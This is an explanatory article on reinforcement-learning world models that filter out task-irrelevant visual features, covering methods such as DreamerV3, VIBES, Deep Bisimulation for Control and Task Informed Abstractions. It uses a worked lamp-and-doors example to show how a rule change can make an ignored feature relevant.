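# When ignored features start to matter: task-filtered world models after a rule change

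## How world models filter for a task, and how a rule change defeats the filter

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts the results of their actions, including the reward. When an agent works from camera images, most of what the camera records is irrelevant to the task, so some methods train the world model to leave the irrelevant part out. Such a task-filtered world model copes well with moving backgrounds, changing light and other clutter. But it learns which features are irrelevant under the rules used in training. If the rules change, the best action may depend on a feature the model has learned to leave out, and the agent may have no way of noticing.

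### From observation to latent state

The usual formal description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) defines it with five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the current state contains all the information from the past that bears on the future. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward.

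An agent with a camera receives an observation, such as a 64-by-64-pixel image, rather than the state itself. A network called the encoder turns that image into a latent state, a much shorter list of numbers that the agent uses to make predictions and choose actions.

Most methods in this field build on a family of agents called Dreamer. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3. At each step, its encoder combines the new image with a running memory of earlier latent states and actions into a latent state. A dynamics predictor estimates that latent state from the memory alone. A reward predictor uses the latent state and the memory to predict the reward, and a decoder uses them to reconstruct the image. The policy learns to earn more predicted reward over short sequences of steps that the model imagines,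 each starting from the latent state of a stored image. Meanwhile, the agent keeps acting in the real environment and stores its experience in a replay buffer, which it continues to train on.

The policy in this design takes only the model's internal state as input, so it cannot use anything the encoder leaves out, even details that are plainly visible in the image.

### Why researchers filter by reward

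DreamerV3's training objective adds several errors together, including the errors in predicting the reward and reconstructing the image. The image error counts every pixel, whether or not it matters to the task. A video playing behind a robot changes thousands of pixels from frame to frame, while a small signal light changes a few, so a model with limited room in its latent state usually lowers its total error more by tracking the video than by tracking the light. In an early example, Ha and Schmidhuber's image compressor in *World Models* (2018) reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls of a Doom level, which was useless to the agent, but failed to reproduce road tiles that mattered in a racing game.

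In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained DreamerV3 and their own method, VIBES, to lift a cube with a robot arm in front of one of 88 indoor scenes. VIBES has no decoder and trains the latent state only to predict the reward and the next latent state. For each frame, the researchers found the five frames from other episodes with the most similar latent states. About 41% of these neighbours shared the frame's background scene under DreamerV3 and 8% under VIBES, compared with about 1% expected from an encoder with no dependence on the background. DreamerV3 still lifted the cube about as well, but with three times as many parameters, so a larger model can make up for the capacity it uses on the background. Extra capacity was not enough on six control tasks with distracting videos, colours and camera movements, where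 VIBES averaged a return of 701 and DreamerV3 277. When Freed and colleagues added image reconstruction back into the VIBES architecture, its average return fell to 417, which suggests that the reconstruction objective itself causes much of the gap.

Filtering can lower returns on clean images. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) added a learned mask to DreamerV3 that dims parts of the image before they reach the encoder. With a new natural image behind the robot at every step, the masked version averaged a return of 490 over six tasks, compared with 397 for plain DreamerV3. With static backgrounds, the masked version did worse, averaging 708 against 777, and on one task, Walker Run, its return was about a third lower (474 against 724), presumably because the mask hid something useful.

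Reward is the obvious criterion for what the model keeps, since it defines the task. The theoretical basis is bisimulation, which treats two states as the same when they give equal rewards and lead to equivalent next states under every action. An agent can plan over the merged states without losing anything, as long as the rewards and transitions don't change. (Later methods replace this yes-or-no test with a distance between states.) *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) makes this condition explicit in its formal setting by splitting the environment's state into a task-relevant part and a noise part, and assuming that the noise evolves on its own and never affects the reward. Under that assumption, discarding the noise is safe by definition. The theory doesn't cover a rule change that makes part of the noise affect the reward.

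Reward is also a narrow signal. In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) built a test in which each image carried four slowly varying quantities and a far more conspicuous distractor. A linear readout could recover the four quantities from the image with an R² of about 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. When a DreamerV3-style model was trained with a single reward that depended on one combination of the four, it kept little else, and its latent state yielded an R² of only 0.10 for all four together. Training with targets for all four raised this to 0.765, and each independent target added one more direction to what the model represented. In a different environment, where the four quantities were plainly visible in every frame, the model learned to represent all of them from reconstruction alone. Reconstruction can therefore preserve a feature that doesn't affect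 reward, provided that nothing more conspicuous crowds it out, whereas training on reward alone creates no such pressure to keep it.

Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3's performance depends mainly on reconstruction and much less on the training signal from reward and value. This is one reason many filtering methods keep some form of decoder. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* that reconstruction captures too much information and reward prediction too little.

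How a network learns also affects which features it drops, so two agents that perform equally well can drop different features. Halvagal and colleagues trained two standard agents to solve the same maze. One learned the value of each action, and its internal states grouped positions that were equivalent in the structure of the maze. The other learned its policy directly, and its internal states grouped positions that called for the same move.

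Researchers have known for years that a model filtered for one task may not suit another. Ha and Schmidhuber warned that a compressor trained alongside reward prediction might need retraining for a new task. Freed and colleagues note the same limitation in VIBES, where the representation has to be relearned when the reward changes because information dropped for one task may be essential for another. Neither paper tests this limitation.

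A distractor is a feature that varies but affects neither the reward nor the best action under the current rules. An ignored feature is visible in the observation, but the policy cannot use it because the filter has dropped it or set it aside. A relevance change is a rule change after which an ignored feature affects the reward or the best action.

### The lamp example

In a small invented task, a lamp is red or green with equal chance on each trial, independently of earlier trials, and the agent picks the left or right door. The task has three possible payoff rules.

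| Rule | Right door pays | Left door pays | Best average without the lamp | Best average with the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 under green, 0 under red | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 1 | 2 under green, 0 under red | 1 | 1.5 |

The agent trains under rule A, where the lamp is a distractor. Red and green are bisimilar because each door gives the same reward under both colours, and the next lamp is equally likely to be red or green whatever the current colour or the door chosen. A perfect filter merges the two colours, and the agent learns that the right-hand door gives a reward of 1 and the left-hand door 0.4. It chooses the right-hand door every time and gets the maximum reward.

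Now rule B replaces rule A. An agent that cannot use the lamp averages 0.5 a trial if it always goes right and 0.4 if it always goes left, and any mixture falls in between. An agent that can use the lamp goes right when it is green, earning 1, and left when it is red, earning 0.4, which averages 0.7. The filter now lowers the best possible average by 0.2 a trial.

At first the change is conspicuous. The gap between the reward the model predicted and the reward it received is the reward prediction error. The old model predicts 1 for the right door. It is correct under green and wrong by 1 under red, so its mean squared error jumps from 0 to 0.5. That figure has two equal parts:

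mean squared error = (error in the average)² + variance of the reward = 0.5² + 0.25 = 0.5

Further training moves the prediction to 0.5, the new average, and removes the first part of the error. The remaining 0.25 is the variance of a fair coin, and it stays for as long as the latent state leaves out the lamp. Each lamp colour is independent of the last, so the rewards show no pattern over time either. A reward predictor that works from this latent state can therefore do no better than treat the right door's reward as 1 or 0 at random.

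The raw images would quickly show that the reward depends on the lamp's color. After the refit, the error is +0.5 on every green trial and −0.5 on every red one. If the reward were a coin flip, the probability of it matching the lamp ten times in a row would be 1 in 1,024. But to find this pattern, a person or some part of the agent has to compare the errors with the lamp's color, which the latent state no longer contains.

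The agent's behaviour doesn't have to change either. The refitted value of the right door, 0.5, is still higher than the left door's 0.4, so the agent keeps going right. An agent that learns in large steps can end up worse off. Suppose it moves its estimate halfway towards each new reward and always takes the door with the higher estimate. Two red trials in a row lower its estimate for the right door from 1 to 0.25, so it switches to the left door, where it receives exactly the 0.4 it predicts. Unless it explores, it stays there, earning less than before and having no prediction error.

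### A change that leaves the agent's rewards alone

Rule C is harder to notice because the right door still gives a reward of 1, as it did under rule A. An agent that always goes right gets the reward it predicts, so its reward prediction error is zero on every trial. An agent that used the lamp would go left under green for 2 and right under red for 1, averaging 1.5. The filter therefore reduces the always-right agent's average reward by 0.5 per trial, two and a half times the reduction under rule B.

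Occasional exploration helps less than one might expect. An agent that tries the left door predicts 0.4 but receives 2 or 0, for a large mean squared error of 1.36. After refitting, the left door's average is 1, the same as the right door's, and the remaining error of 1 looks like noise. An agent without access to the lamp therefore learns that the left door has become a gamble, but still has no reason to prefer it.

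Changes in relevance therefore come in two kinds. Some, like rule B, alter the rewards that the agent receives under its current policy. Others, like rule C, alter only the rewards for actions that the agent does not take. No reward monitor, however sensitive, can detect the second kind unless the agent acts differently.

Booker and Majumdar (2022), in *Switching Attention in Time-Varying Environments via Bayesian Inference of Abstractions*, tested a case close to rule B on a physical robot. The four-legged robot earns reward by staying near whichever of two people holds a "treat", a printed tag. While the first person holds it, bisimulation merges all states that differ only in the second person's position, so the robot's policy ignores the second person. Then the first person hands the treat to the second. The robot has two ready-made abstractions, one for each person. After every reward,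 it computes how probable that reward was under each abstraction, given the positions of both people, and follows the policy of the more probable one. Over 12 trials of about a minute, with one to three handovers each, the robot identified the right person 91% of the time and took 0.37 seconds on average to switch.

That is fast, but the robot had two advantages that a learned filter lacks. The researchers supplied both abstractions in advance, and the part of the system that checked for a switch still had access to both people's positions. With the same advantages, the lamp agent would find rule B easy. The first red trial would rule out rule A, because the reward would be 0 where rule A predicts 1, and the average wait for a red lamp is two trials.

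Even this agent would fail to detect rule C as long as it kept going right, because the right door gives a reward of 1 under both rules. Booker and Majumdar suggest, as future work, policies that act to reduce the robot's uncertainty about which abstraction applies. For the lamp agent, that would mean trying the left door now and then. If rule A still holds, the agent loses 0.6 on each try. If rule C holds, the agent finds out on the first try, because the left door gives 2 or 0 instead of 0.4, and it then gains an average of 0.5 on every later trial.

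### Four questions to ask of a filter

The lamp example separates four things that are easy to run together.

In the lamp example, the raw observation still contains the ignored feature, since the camera keeps recording the lamp's colour. This can be less clear when the filter acts on the image itself. TaskSense lays a grid of 8 by 8 cells over the image and dims those with low attention, so very little information about a lamp in a dimmed cell may reach the encoder. A replay buffer that stores the original images keeps the lamp's colour, but only trials from after the rule change pair that colour with the new rewards.

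Vakalis separates the question of whether the latent state contains a feature from whether the training data could reveal it, and tests the first by freezing the model and fitting a simple readout to the latent state. A failed readout does not prove that the feature is missing, because the information may be there in a form the readout cannot use. Even when the readout succeeds, the policy may ignore the feature, because some methods store irrelevant features in a second latent state that the policy never reads.

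Under rule B, the reward prediction error rises for a while. The errors in reconstructing the current image and predicting the next one do not, because the lamp looks the same as before and turns red just as often. A model can therefore reconstruct and predict images perfectly and still be wrong about the reward they lead to. Under rule C, even the reward prediction error does not rise until the agent opens the other door.

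Whether the agent can recover depends on whether training continues after the change and reaches the encoder. With a frozen encoder, the error of 0.25 is permanent. With a trainable encoder, the error can fall, as the simplest linear version shows. Suppose green is coded as +1 and red as −1, the encoder passes the colour on with strength *w*, and the reward predictor multiplies it by *v*. Once the average is right, the mean squared error for the right door is (0.5 − *vw*)². Gradient descent changes *w* in proportion to *v*(0.5 − *vw*) and *v* in proportion to *w*(0.5 − *vw*). If the filter has brought both to exactly zero, neither changes, and the agent still can't distinguish the colours. If either is even slightly above zero, both grow until *vw* reaches 0.5 and the error disappears. A penalty on extra information in the latent state opposes this growth, so whether the encoder starts passing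 on the lamp's colour again depends on which effect is stronger.

Old experience slows the recovery further. Suppose the encoder does pass on the colour, and a fraction *f* of the stored trials with a red lamp and the right door date from after the switch to rule B. The model's best prediction for that combination is then 1 − *f*, which falls below the left door's 0.4 only when *f* exceeds 0.6. Until then, even an agent that can use the lamp keeps going right under red.

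## Deep Bisimulation for Control: merging states that earn the same reward

Bisimulation gives an exact test for which states an agent can merge without losing reward. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) turns this test into a method for training neural networks, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). DBC trains an encoder so that the distance between two latent states matches the difference in the rewards that follow from them. Images that lead to the same rewards end up close together, however different they look. DBC has no decoder. It learns to predict the next latent state, but uses those predictions only to train the encoder, not to plan.

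### From a yes-or-no test to a distance

Formally, two states *i* and *j* are bisimilar if they meet two conditions for every action *a*:

- They give the same reward: R(i, a) = R(j, a).
- They have the same probability of leading to each group *G* of bisimilar states: P(G | i, a) = P(G | j, a).

The second condition requires only that the next states fall into the same groups with the same probabilities, so the states themselves can differ. A walking robot in front of a beach can therefore be bisimilar to the same robot in front of a street, even though every later frame will also differ.

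The test is brittle. If the right door paid 1 under green and 0.999 under red, the two colours would no longer be bisimilar, although the difference hardly matters. A bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no answer with a distance:

d(i, j) = max over *a* of [ (1 − c) × |R(i, a) − R(j, a)| + c × W(P(i, a), P(j, a)) ]

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. In the second, W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of next states, which is the smallest average distance, measured by *d*, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The number *c*, at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much future differences count. Because *d* appears on both sides, the usual way to compute it is to start with all distances at 0 and apply the formula repeatedly until they settle.

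In the lamp example, the next lamp is equally likely to be red or green whatever the agent does, so W is 0 and only the reward term remains. With c = 0.9, the distance between red and green is a tenth of the larger of the two doors' reward differences. The distance is 0 under rule A, 0.1 under rule B (where the right door's rewards differ by 1) and 0.2 under rule C (where the left door's differ by 2). The metric therefore detects both kinds of relevance change, including the one that does not change the agent's own rewards.

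The difficulty is the maximum over actions. A robot arm has infinitely many possible actions, and an agent in training has tried few of them in any given state. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, add that the maximum is too pessimistic when the aim is to evaluate or improve one particular policy, because it counts differences that the policy never encounters. DBC therefore uses a policy-dependent version, which replaces the maximum with an average over the actions that the current policy takes. The lamp example shows what this changes:

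| Rule | All actions | Policy-dependent, always right | Policy-dependent, always left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

For an agent that always goes right, the distance between red and green under rule C is 0. This is correct for that policy, since both are equally valuable under it. But they are not equally valuable to an agent that could change its policy, and merging them removes the information it would need to find a better policy. A similar problem arises under rule B, where an agent that has switched to the left door also gets a distance of 0.

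### How DBC trains the encoder

At each step, the agent encodes its observation, acts, and stores the observation, the action, the reward and the next observation in a replay buffer. It then draws a batch of 128 stored steps and shuffles a copy of the batch, which gives 128 random pairs. For each pair, the encoder's loss is

J = ( ‖z_i − z_j‖ − |r_i − r_j| − γ W₂(i, j) )²

Here z_i and z_j are the two latent states, ‖z_i − z_j‖ is the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates, r_i and r_j are the stored rewards, and γ is the discount factor. W₂ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance, applied to the model's predictions of the two next latent states. DBC assumes that each prediction is a Gaussian (a bell curve), which makes W₂ easy to calculate. The loss is 0 when the latent distance equals the reward difference plus γ times W₂. Since this loss has no factor of 1 − c, the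 target distance under rule B for an agent that always goes right is 1 instead of 0.1.

DBC trains its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action and gives the policy a bonus for staying somewhat random. DBC also trains its encoder to reduce errors in SAC's value estimates, so both these errors and the bisimulation loss affect what the encoder keeps.

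### Frozen and retrained encoders

Suppose the encoder has merged red and green under rule A, and the agent always goes right when rule B begins. For simplicity, suppose also that the agent trains only on trials after the change.

With a frozen encoder, the agent still can't use the lamp and keeps going right, but its bisimulation loss rises. Half of all random pairs contain two different lamp colours, and their rewards differ by 1 while their latent distance is 0, so the average loss is 0.5. The average loss would also be 0.5 if the right door had started giving a reward of 1 or 0 at random, because half of all pairs would still differ by 1, so the frozen encoder's loss can't be used to tell whether the lamp has become relevant or the reward is just noisy.

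An encoder that keeps training can separate the two cases because the replay buffer holds the original observations for it to process again. If color determines the reward, placing green and red a distance of 1 apart fits every pair exactly, and the loss falls to 0. If rewards are random, no arrangement of the images predicts which pairs will differ, and the average loss can't fall below 0.25, the variance of a fair coin. To test which case holds, a researcher could copy the encoder, retrain the copy on recent images, and check whether its loss on fresh trials falls below 0.25. DBC doesn't include this test, but its ordinary training would gradually correct the encoder in the same way.

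How gradually the trace of the lamp grows depends on how the code measures latent distance. Suppose the encoder places green at +*w* and red at −*w*, with *w* small but positive. The loss for a red-green pair is (2*w* − 1)², whose slope is about −4 however small *w* is, so even a faint trace grows at full speed. In the linear example of the previous section, growth was slow at first because it was proportional to the trace. But Luo and colleagues report that DBC's published code measures latent distance with a Huber function, which squares small differences. The slope then shrinks along with *w*, and a faint trace again grows slowly. If *w* is exactly 0, this loss doesn't move it in either version.

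Old experience in DBC's buffer, which holds a million steps, adds a further delay. If the buffer is full of rule A trials when rule B begins, only a tenth of the stored red trials have a reward of 0 after 100,000 new trials. The best-fitting distance between the colours is then 0.1 instead of 1. By the calculation in the previous section, the agent starts going left under red only when more than 60% of the stored red trials are new, which takes over 600,000 trials.

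Under rule C, retraining on raw images is not enough. If the agent always goes right, every stored reward is 1 both before and after the change, so the loss does not push the encoder to separate the colours. SAC's randomness may help, but the bisimulation loss makes poor use of it. If the agent goes left in 5% of trials, the rewards in a red-green pair differ by 0.1 on average. The rewards in a same-colour pair differ by almost as much, 0.095, because the agent sometimes chose different doors. The value estimates are more useful because they take the action as an input. For the left door they are wrong by +1 under green and −1 under red, and correcting these errors directly pushes the encoder to keep the colour. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) is one attempt to connect a bisimulation metric to the choice of what to explore.

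These results all follow from DBC's equations. Zhang and colleagues did not change which features mattered during training, so the actual speed of recovery is unknown.

### What the theory guarantees

Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on how much value merging can cost. If an agent merges states that lie within a distance ε of one another, the optimal value of a state in the original problem and in the merged problem differ by at most

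2ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − c))

If merging is exact, ε is 0 and the agent loses nothing. The limit can be loose when merging is approximate. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ and c are both 0.99, total discounted reward can't exceed 100, but an ε of 0.001 allows an error of 20.

A change of reward undermines the guarantee because it changes *d*. Under rule A, the distance between red and green is 0, so the theory implies that the two colours have the same optimal value. Their optimal values differ by 0.6 under rule B (1 for green, 0.4 for red) and by 1 under rule C (2 for green, 1 for red). The theorem still holds for the new distances, but the encoder was trained on the distances from the old reward.

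A second theorem concerns new tasks. It uses causal ancestors, which are variables that affect the reward either directly or through other variables. If the reward depends on a robot's speed, which depends on its joint angles, then the speed and the joint angles are both causal ancestors. According to the theorem, a bisimulation representation contains information about all the causal ancestors of its reward. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the representation will work for a new reward if all of that reward's causal ancestors are also causal ancestors of the old one.

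The paper gives the example of a representation learned for walking, which will probably serve for running because both tasks depend on forward velocity and the factors behind it. It won't serve for picking up objects, because the encoder will have ignored the objects. The first half of the proof makes the point generally by showing that changing a variable that is not a causal ancestor of the reward moves the state by a distance of exactly 0. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a relevance change that adds a new causal ancestor.

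Even when the theorem's condition holds, the representation can also lose information that the new task needs. Suppose there are two lamps, each independently red or green with equal probability on every trial, and the right-hand door gives a reward of 1 if their colours match and 0 if they don't. Both lamps are causal ancestors of the reward, but two red lamps are bisimilar to two green lamps, so a perfect filter keeps only whether the colours match. If the rule changes so that the door gives a reward of 1 when the first lamp is green, the new reward depends on a subset of the old causal ancestors, as the condition requires. But the representation is useless for the new task, because knowing whether the colours match leaves the first lamp equally likely to be red or green.

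Something similar seems to happen in trained networks. Freed and colleagues examined their bisimulation-based method, VIBES, on a task where a two-jointed arm has to reach a goal. The nearest neighbours of a latent state included scenes where the arm and the goal had rotated together about the centre. The best movements are the same in all these scenes, so merging them doesn't hurt performance on this task. But if a new reward depended on whether the arm pointed up, the encoder might have discarded the absolute angle it needed, even though the arm's joint angles were causal ancestors of the original reward.

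### What Zhang and colleagues tested

The main experiments used simulated robots from the DeepMind Control suite, a standard set of movement tasks, with three kinds of background: plain, moving coloured circles, and natural video. With plain backgrounds, a reconstruction-based method called SLAC generally did best. When the circles were added, DBC performed about as well as before, while the other methods began to do worse. With natural video, DBC did substantially better than the others. An encoder trained with the circles also worked with natural video, which was not in its training data.

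The driving experiment used the CARLA simulator. Five cameras on the car's roof gave a 300-degree view of a highway with 20 other vehicles. The agent earned reward for progress and lost reward for collisions and steering. The researchers compared DBC with plain SAC and with DeepMDP, which trains its encoder to predict the reward and the next latent state but uses no bisimulation metric. The figures are averages over 100 episodes after 100,000 training steps.

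| Measure | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes at 100 metres | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Distance driven (metres) | 123.2 | 106.7 | 179.0 |
| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |
| Average steering | 16.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |

DBC drove farthest, although its crashes were harder than DeepMDP's. In a plot of its latent states, scenes with an obstacle on the right lay close together whether the obstacle was a dark wall, a bright car or a truck. The type of obstacle made no difference under this reward, but it would matter under a rule that penalised hitting a vehicle more heavily than hitting a wall.

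One experiment did change the reward. The researchers trained an encoder on a walking task with moving circles in the background, froze it, and trained new SAC agents on top of it to stand and to run. The frozen encoder was good enough for both. Standing and running depend on the body's posture and speed, as walking does, so the experiment supports the theorem where its condition holds but doesn't test what happens when an ignored feature starts to matter. Such a test would have to keep the frozen walking encoder and tie the new reward to the background, for example by rewarding the robot for walking only when most of the circles are on the left.

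### How much the metric contributes

Losing ignored features might be acceptable if bisimulation training made agents much more robust. Luo and colleagues tested this in 370 task configurations, which combined 34 tasks (20 with numerical observations and 14 with images) with different kinds and amounts of noise. They compared DBC and four other methods that learn similar metrics with two baselines that don't, SAC and DeepMDP.

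They measured returns and also what the encoder filtered out. For the second purpose they introduced the denoising factor:

denoising factor = (N − P) / (N + P)

P is the average latent distance between observations that share the same task-relevant state but have different noise, and N is the average latent distance between observations drawn at random. If P is 1 and N is 3, the factor is 0.5. An encoder that removes the noise completely has P = 0 and a factor of 1. A high factor is a bad sign if one of the noise variables later starts to affect the reward, because an encoder with a factor of 1 has kept no information about that variable.

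DBC performed worst of the seven methods throughout, while SAC and DeepMDP did well on both numerical and image tasks. This had escaped notice partly because studies in this area usually test with greyscale video backgrounds, which Luo and colleagues found barely harder than plain ones for SAC and DeepMDP. Random noise in every background pixel was much harder.

Some apparently minor design choices mattered more than the metric. On six of the tasks with numerical observations, the researchers added layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in each latent state to a standard range. On Walker Run, this raised DBC's return from 24 to 343 and DeepMDP's from 348 to 776, slightly above the 761 of SimSR, the best metric-learning method on numerical tasks.

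To isolate the metric's effect, the researchers also trained a separate encoder on the metric loss alone, using data collected by a SAC agent. It filtered out some noise, but less than an encoder trained only to predict its own next latent state. Adding the metric loss to that prediction loss generally didn't improve the denoising factor. This experiment is the strongest evidence that the metric itself contributes little, because the methods it compares don't differ in policy or data. The experiment covers six tasks, all with numerical observations.

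DBC also came last in Freed and colleagues' newer results, with an average return of 68 on the six distracting control tasks where VIBES averaged 701. VIBES is also based on bisimulation, so the low score reflects how DBC learns the metric rather than bisimulation itself.

Dropping the metric loss wouldn't protect an agent from a relevance change, though. DeepMDP's encoder only needs to predict the reward and its own next latent state, and under rule A the lamp helps with neither. SAC's encoder learns from value estimates, which don't depend on the lamp either. These simpler methods may keep some information about the lamp by accident, but nothing in their training preserves it.

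Luo and colleagues also explain why the policy-dependent metric can fail to remove noise. The original metric always gives a distance of 0 between observations that differ only in noise, but the policy-dependent version does so only if the policy ignores the noise. Suppose that under rule A, an agent habitually goes left when the lamp is red. It earns 0.4 under red and 1 under green, so the distance between the colours is 0.06 (with c = 0.9) and training pushes the encoder to keep the colour. This bad habit would preserve the information that rule B later requires. As the agent improves under rule A and drops the habit, the distance falls to 0.

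### When rewards barely vary

The bisimulation loss gets its training signal from differences in reward, so the signal is weak when rewards are rare or nearly constant. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, showed that the policy-dependent metric can then fail in two opposite ways.

The first failure is collapse, in which the encoder maps every observation to the same point. In deterministic environments, the average distance between states is provably proportional to the average difference between their rewards under the current policy. If an agent has not yet found any reward, all the differences are 0 and so are all the distances. The encoder can then satisfy the metric perfectly by collapsing, which destroys the information the agent would need to find a reward. The original metric is less vulnerable because it also compares actions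 that the policy doesn't take.

The second failure is explosion, in which the latent states grow without limit. The target distance between two states includes the distance between their predicted next states. If the predicted states are consistently farther apart than the current ones, each update raises the next target. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists both failures and the reliance on Gaussian predictions among DBC's weaknesses.

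Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong reproduced the second failure in a pole-balancing task, where they shrank the range of angles that earned reward to 1% of its normal size. DBC's latent states exploded in size, and the method failed to learn the task. The researchers then capped the size of the latent states, gave the agent an extra reward for reaching states that its model predicted badly, and trained the encoder to identify which action had led from one latent state to the next. The cap alone improved results on the pole task. When they added irrelevant random numbers to the observations, plain SAC failed as well, but DBC with the cap and the extra reward still solved the task.

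A successful agent's rewards can vary as little as those of an agent that has found no reward. The always-right agent under rule A receives a reward of 1 on every trial, so the policy-dependent distance between any two of its states is 0. Rule C leaves this unchanged. The three remedies wouldn't help the agent notice the lamp. The cap only limits distances. Predicting the action preserves features that the agent can influence, and neither door affects the lamp. The extra reward for surprise favours actions with unpredictable results, but the next lamp is equally unpredictable after either door, so the agent has no added reason to try the left one.

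The paper warns that this kind of filtering can remove information the agent treats as irrelevant, "potentially leading to unsafe decisions in unseen scenarios", but does not test such a scenario.

### Newer versions of the metric

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, object to how the policy-dependent metric averages rewards. In their example, an agent chooses at random between two actions in each of two states. In each state, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but the rewarded action differs between the states. The only other state always gives 0.5, so the average reward is 0.5 everywhere, and the metric puts the first two states at distance 0 even though the best action in each is different.

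Their revision compares pairs of states and actions, and averages the reward differences instead of taking the difference between average rewards. It also learns how much weight to give immediate rewards relative to the future. The researchers applied it to two existing methods, MICo and SimSR, on nine control tasks without added distractors. On Reacher Hard, MICo's return rose from 307 to 963 and SimSR's from 95 to 857. The original versions mostly did worse than DrQ-v2, the image-based learner they were built on. After the revision, MICo beat DrQ-v2 on eight of the nine tasks, and SimSR beat it on all nine. These results are averages of only three training runs.

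For the lamp, the revision would help once the agent had tried the left door. Under rule C, going left under green and going left under red are separate state-action pairs whose rewards differ by 2, so training pushes the encoder to keep the colour. An agent that always goes right never generates those pairs, so the revised distance between red and green is still 0.

Zurek and colleagues recast the metrics as a two-player game whose value is the distance between two states. The first player chooses one of the states and an action there, trying to expose a difference in reward. The second chooses an action in the other state, trying to match the reward. The first player scores the difference between the two rewards, and play continues from the next pair of states. This distance remains well defined when future rewards aren't discounted, which earlier definitions did not ensure.

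If the second player has to copy the first player's action, the game gives the original metric. If the second player can choose any action, it gives the more lenient lax bisimulation metric. Under rule C, the first player would choose the left door under green, for a reward of 2. The best match under red is the right door, with a reward of 1, so the score is 1. Under rule B, the first player would choose the right door under green, for a reward of 1. The best match under red is the left door, with a reward of 0.4, so the score is 0.6. In the lamp example, these scores equal the differences in optimal value between the colours. The lax metric therefore also detects both rule changes, but computing it requires knowing the reward for every door under every colour, which an agent that always goes right doesn't know.

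VIBES avoids calculating distances. It trains a second network, the adversary, to predict the next latent state from the full history of observations, while the world model makes the same prediction from only the current latent state and action. If the adversary predicts better, the encoder has dropped something useful, and training pushes the encoder to restore it. But this doesn't restore a lamp that the encoder has dropped, even under rule B. The lamp doesn't affect the next latent state, which is all the adversary predicts, so observing it doesn't improve the adversary's prediction.

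The VIBES objective does not itself require the encoder to discard anything. Freed and colleagues note that an encoder that kept the entire history would satisfy it equally well. The encoder discards information because the latent state can carry only a limited amount, so some irrelevant detail can survive. In a task where a robot arm turns a tap, 5.6% of a frame's nearest neighbours in the latent space shared its background scene, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Retraining after a rule change could build on this surviving detail.

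The theory behind VIBES also defines the quantity an agent would need to notice rule B, which is how much information the full history adds about the reward beyond the latent state and action. For the always-right agent under rule B, this is one bit per trial, because the lamp determines a reward that otherwise looks like a fair coin flip. If the reward really were a coin flip, the quantity would be zero. The training objective has the same value in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them, and Freed and colleagues say the quantity can't be estimated directly. It could be approximated with a second reward predictor that has access to the raw images. Under rule B, this predictor would learn to predict the right door's reward, while the ordinary one stayed at chance. Under rule C, the two would make the same predictions until the agent tried the left door.

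## Task Informed Abstractions: a second model for the irrelevant features

Once DBC's encoder has fully merged red and green, its latent state contains no information about the lamp. Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), which Fu and colleagues proposed in 2021, also keeps the lamp from the policy, but stores it in a second world model. TIA trains the two models together. The task model learns the features that predict reward, and the distractor model learns the rest of the image. The policy reads only the task model's latent state. When the rules change, the agent may therefore already have the feature it needs in the distractor model, which its policy doesn't read.

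### Why Fu and colleagues added a second model

Fu and colleagues began with an experiment on the original Dreamer agent in Cheetah Run, where a simulated cheetah earns reward for running fast. They trained world models of half, one and two times the usual size, first with a plain background and then with a video behind the cheetah. With the plain background, size made little difference, so even the smallest model had room for everything the task required. With the video, which replaced 83% of the pixels, all three did much worse, and the larger models did better than the smaller ones. Running requires the same information in both versions, so the video must have been using up the extra capacity.

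DBC avoids this problem by having no decoder, but a model can learn too little from reward alone. In Fu and colleagues' example, the position of a humanoid robot's centre of mass is enough to predict its reward for moving forward, but the policy may need the whole pose to choose the next movement. TIA therefore keeps image reconstruction and uses a separate model for the background.

### How TIA divides the image

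TIA splits the latent state into a task state, s⁺, and a distractor state, s⁻, and makes three assumptions about them:

- The reward depends only on s⁺.
- s⁻ carries no information about the reward.
- Each state evolves without influence from the other, although the agent's actions may affect both.

The third assumption can fail in real scenes, for example when a distracting block collides with the target. Fu and colleagues expect the task model to capture features that interact strongly with the target, and the distractor model to capture those that only pass in front of it.

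Training maximises a separate objective for each model:

task model: ln q(o | s⁺, s⁻) + ln q(r | s⁺) − β KL⁺

distractor model: ln q(o | s⁺, s⁻) + λ_Os ln q(o | s⁻) − λ_Radv max ln q(r | s⁻) − β KL⁻

Here o is the image, r is the reward, and each ln q term is the log of the probability that a predictor gives to what actually happened, so higher is better. KL⁺ and KL⁻ measure how much each latent state changes when the model uses the new image instead of predicting from memory. They penalize storing information that the model could not predict.

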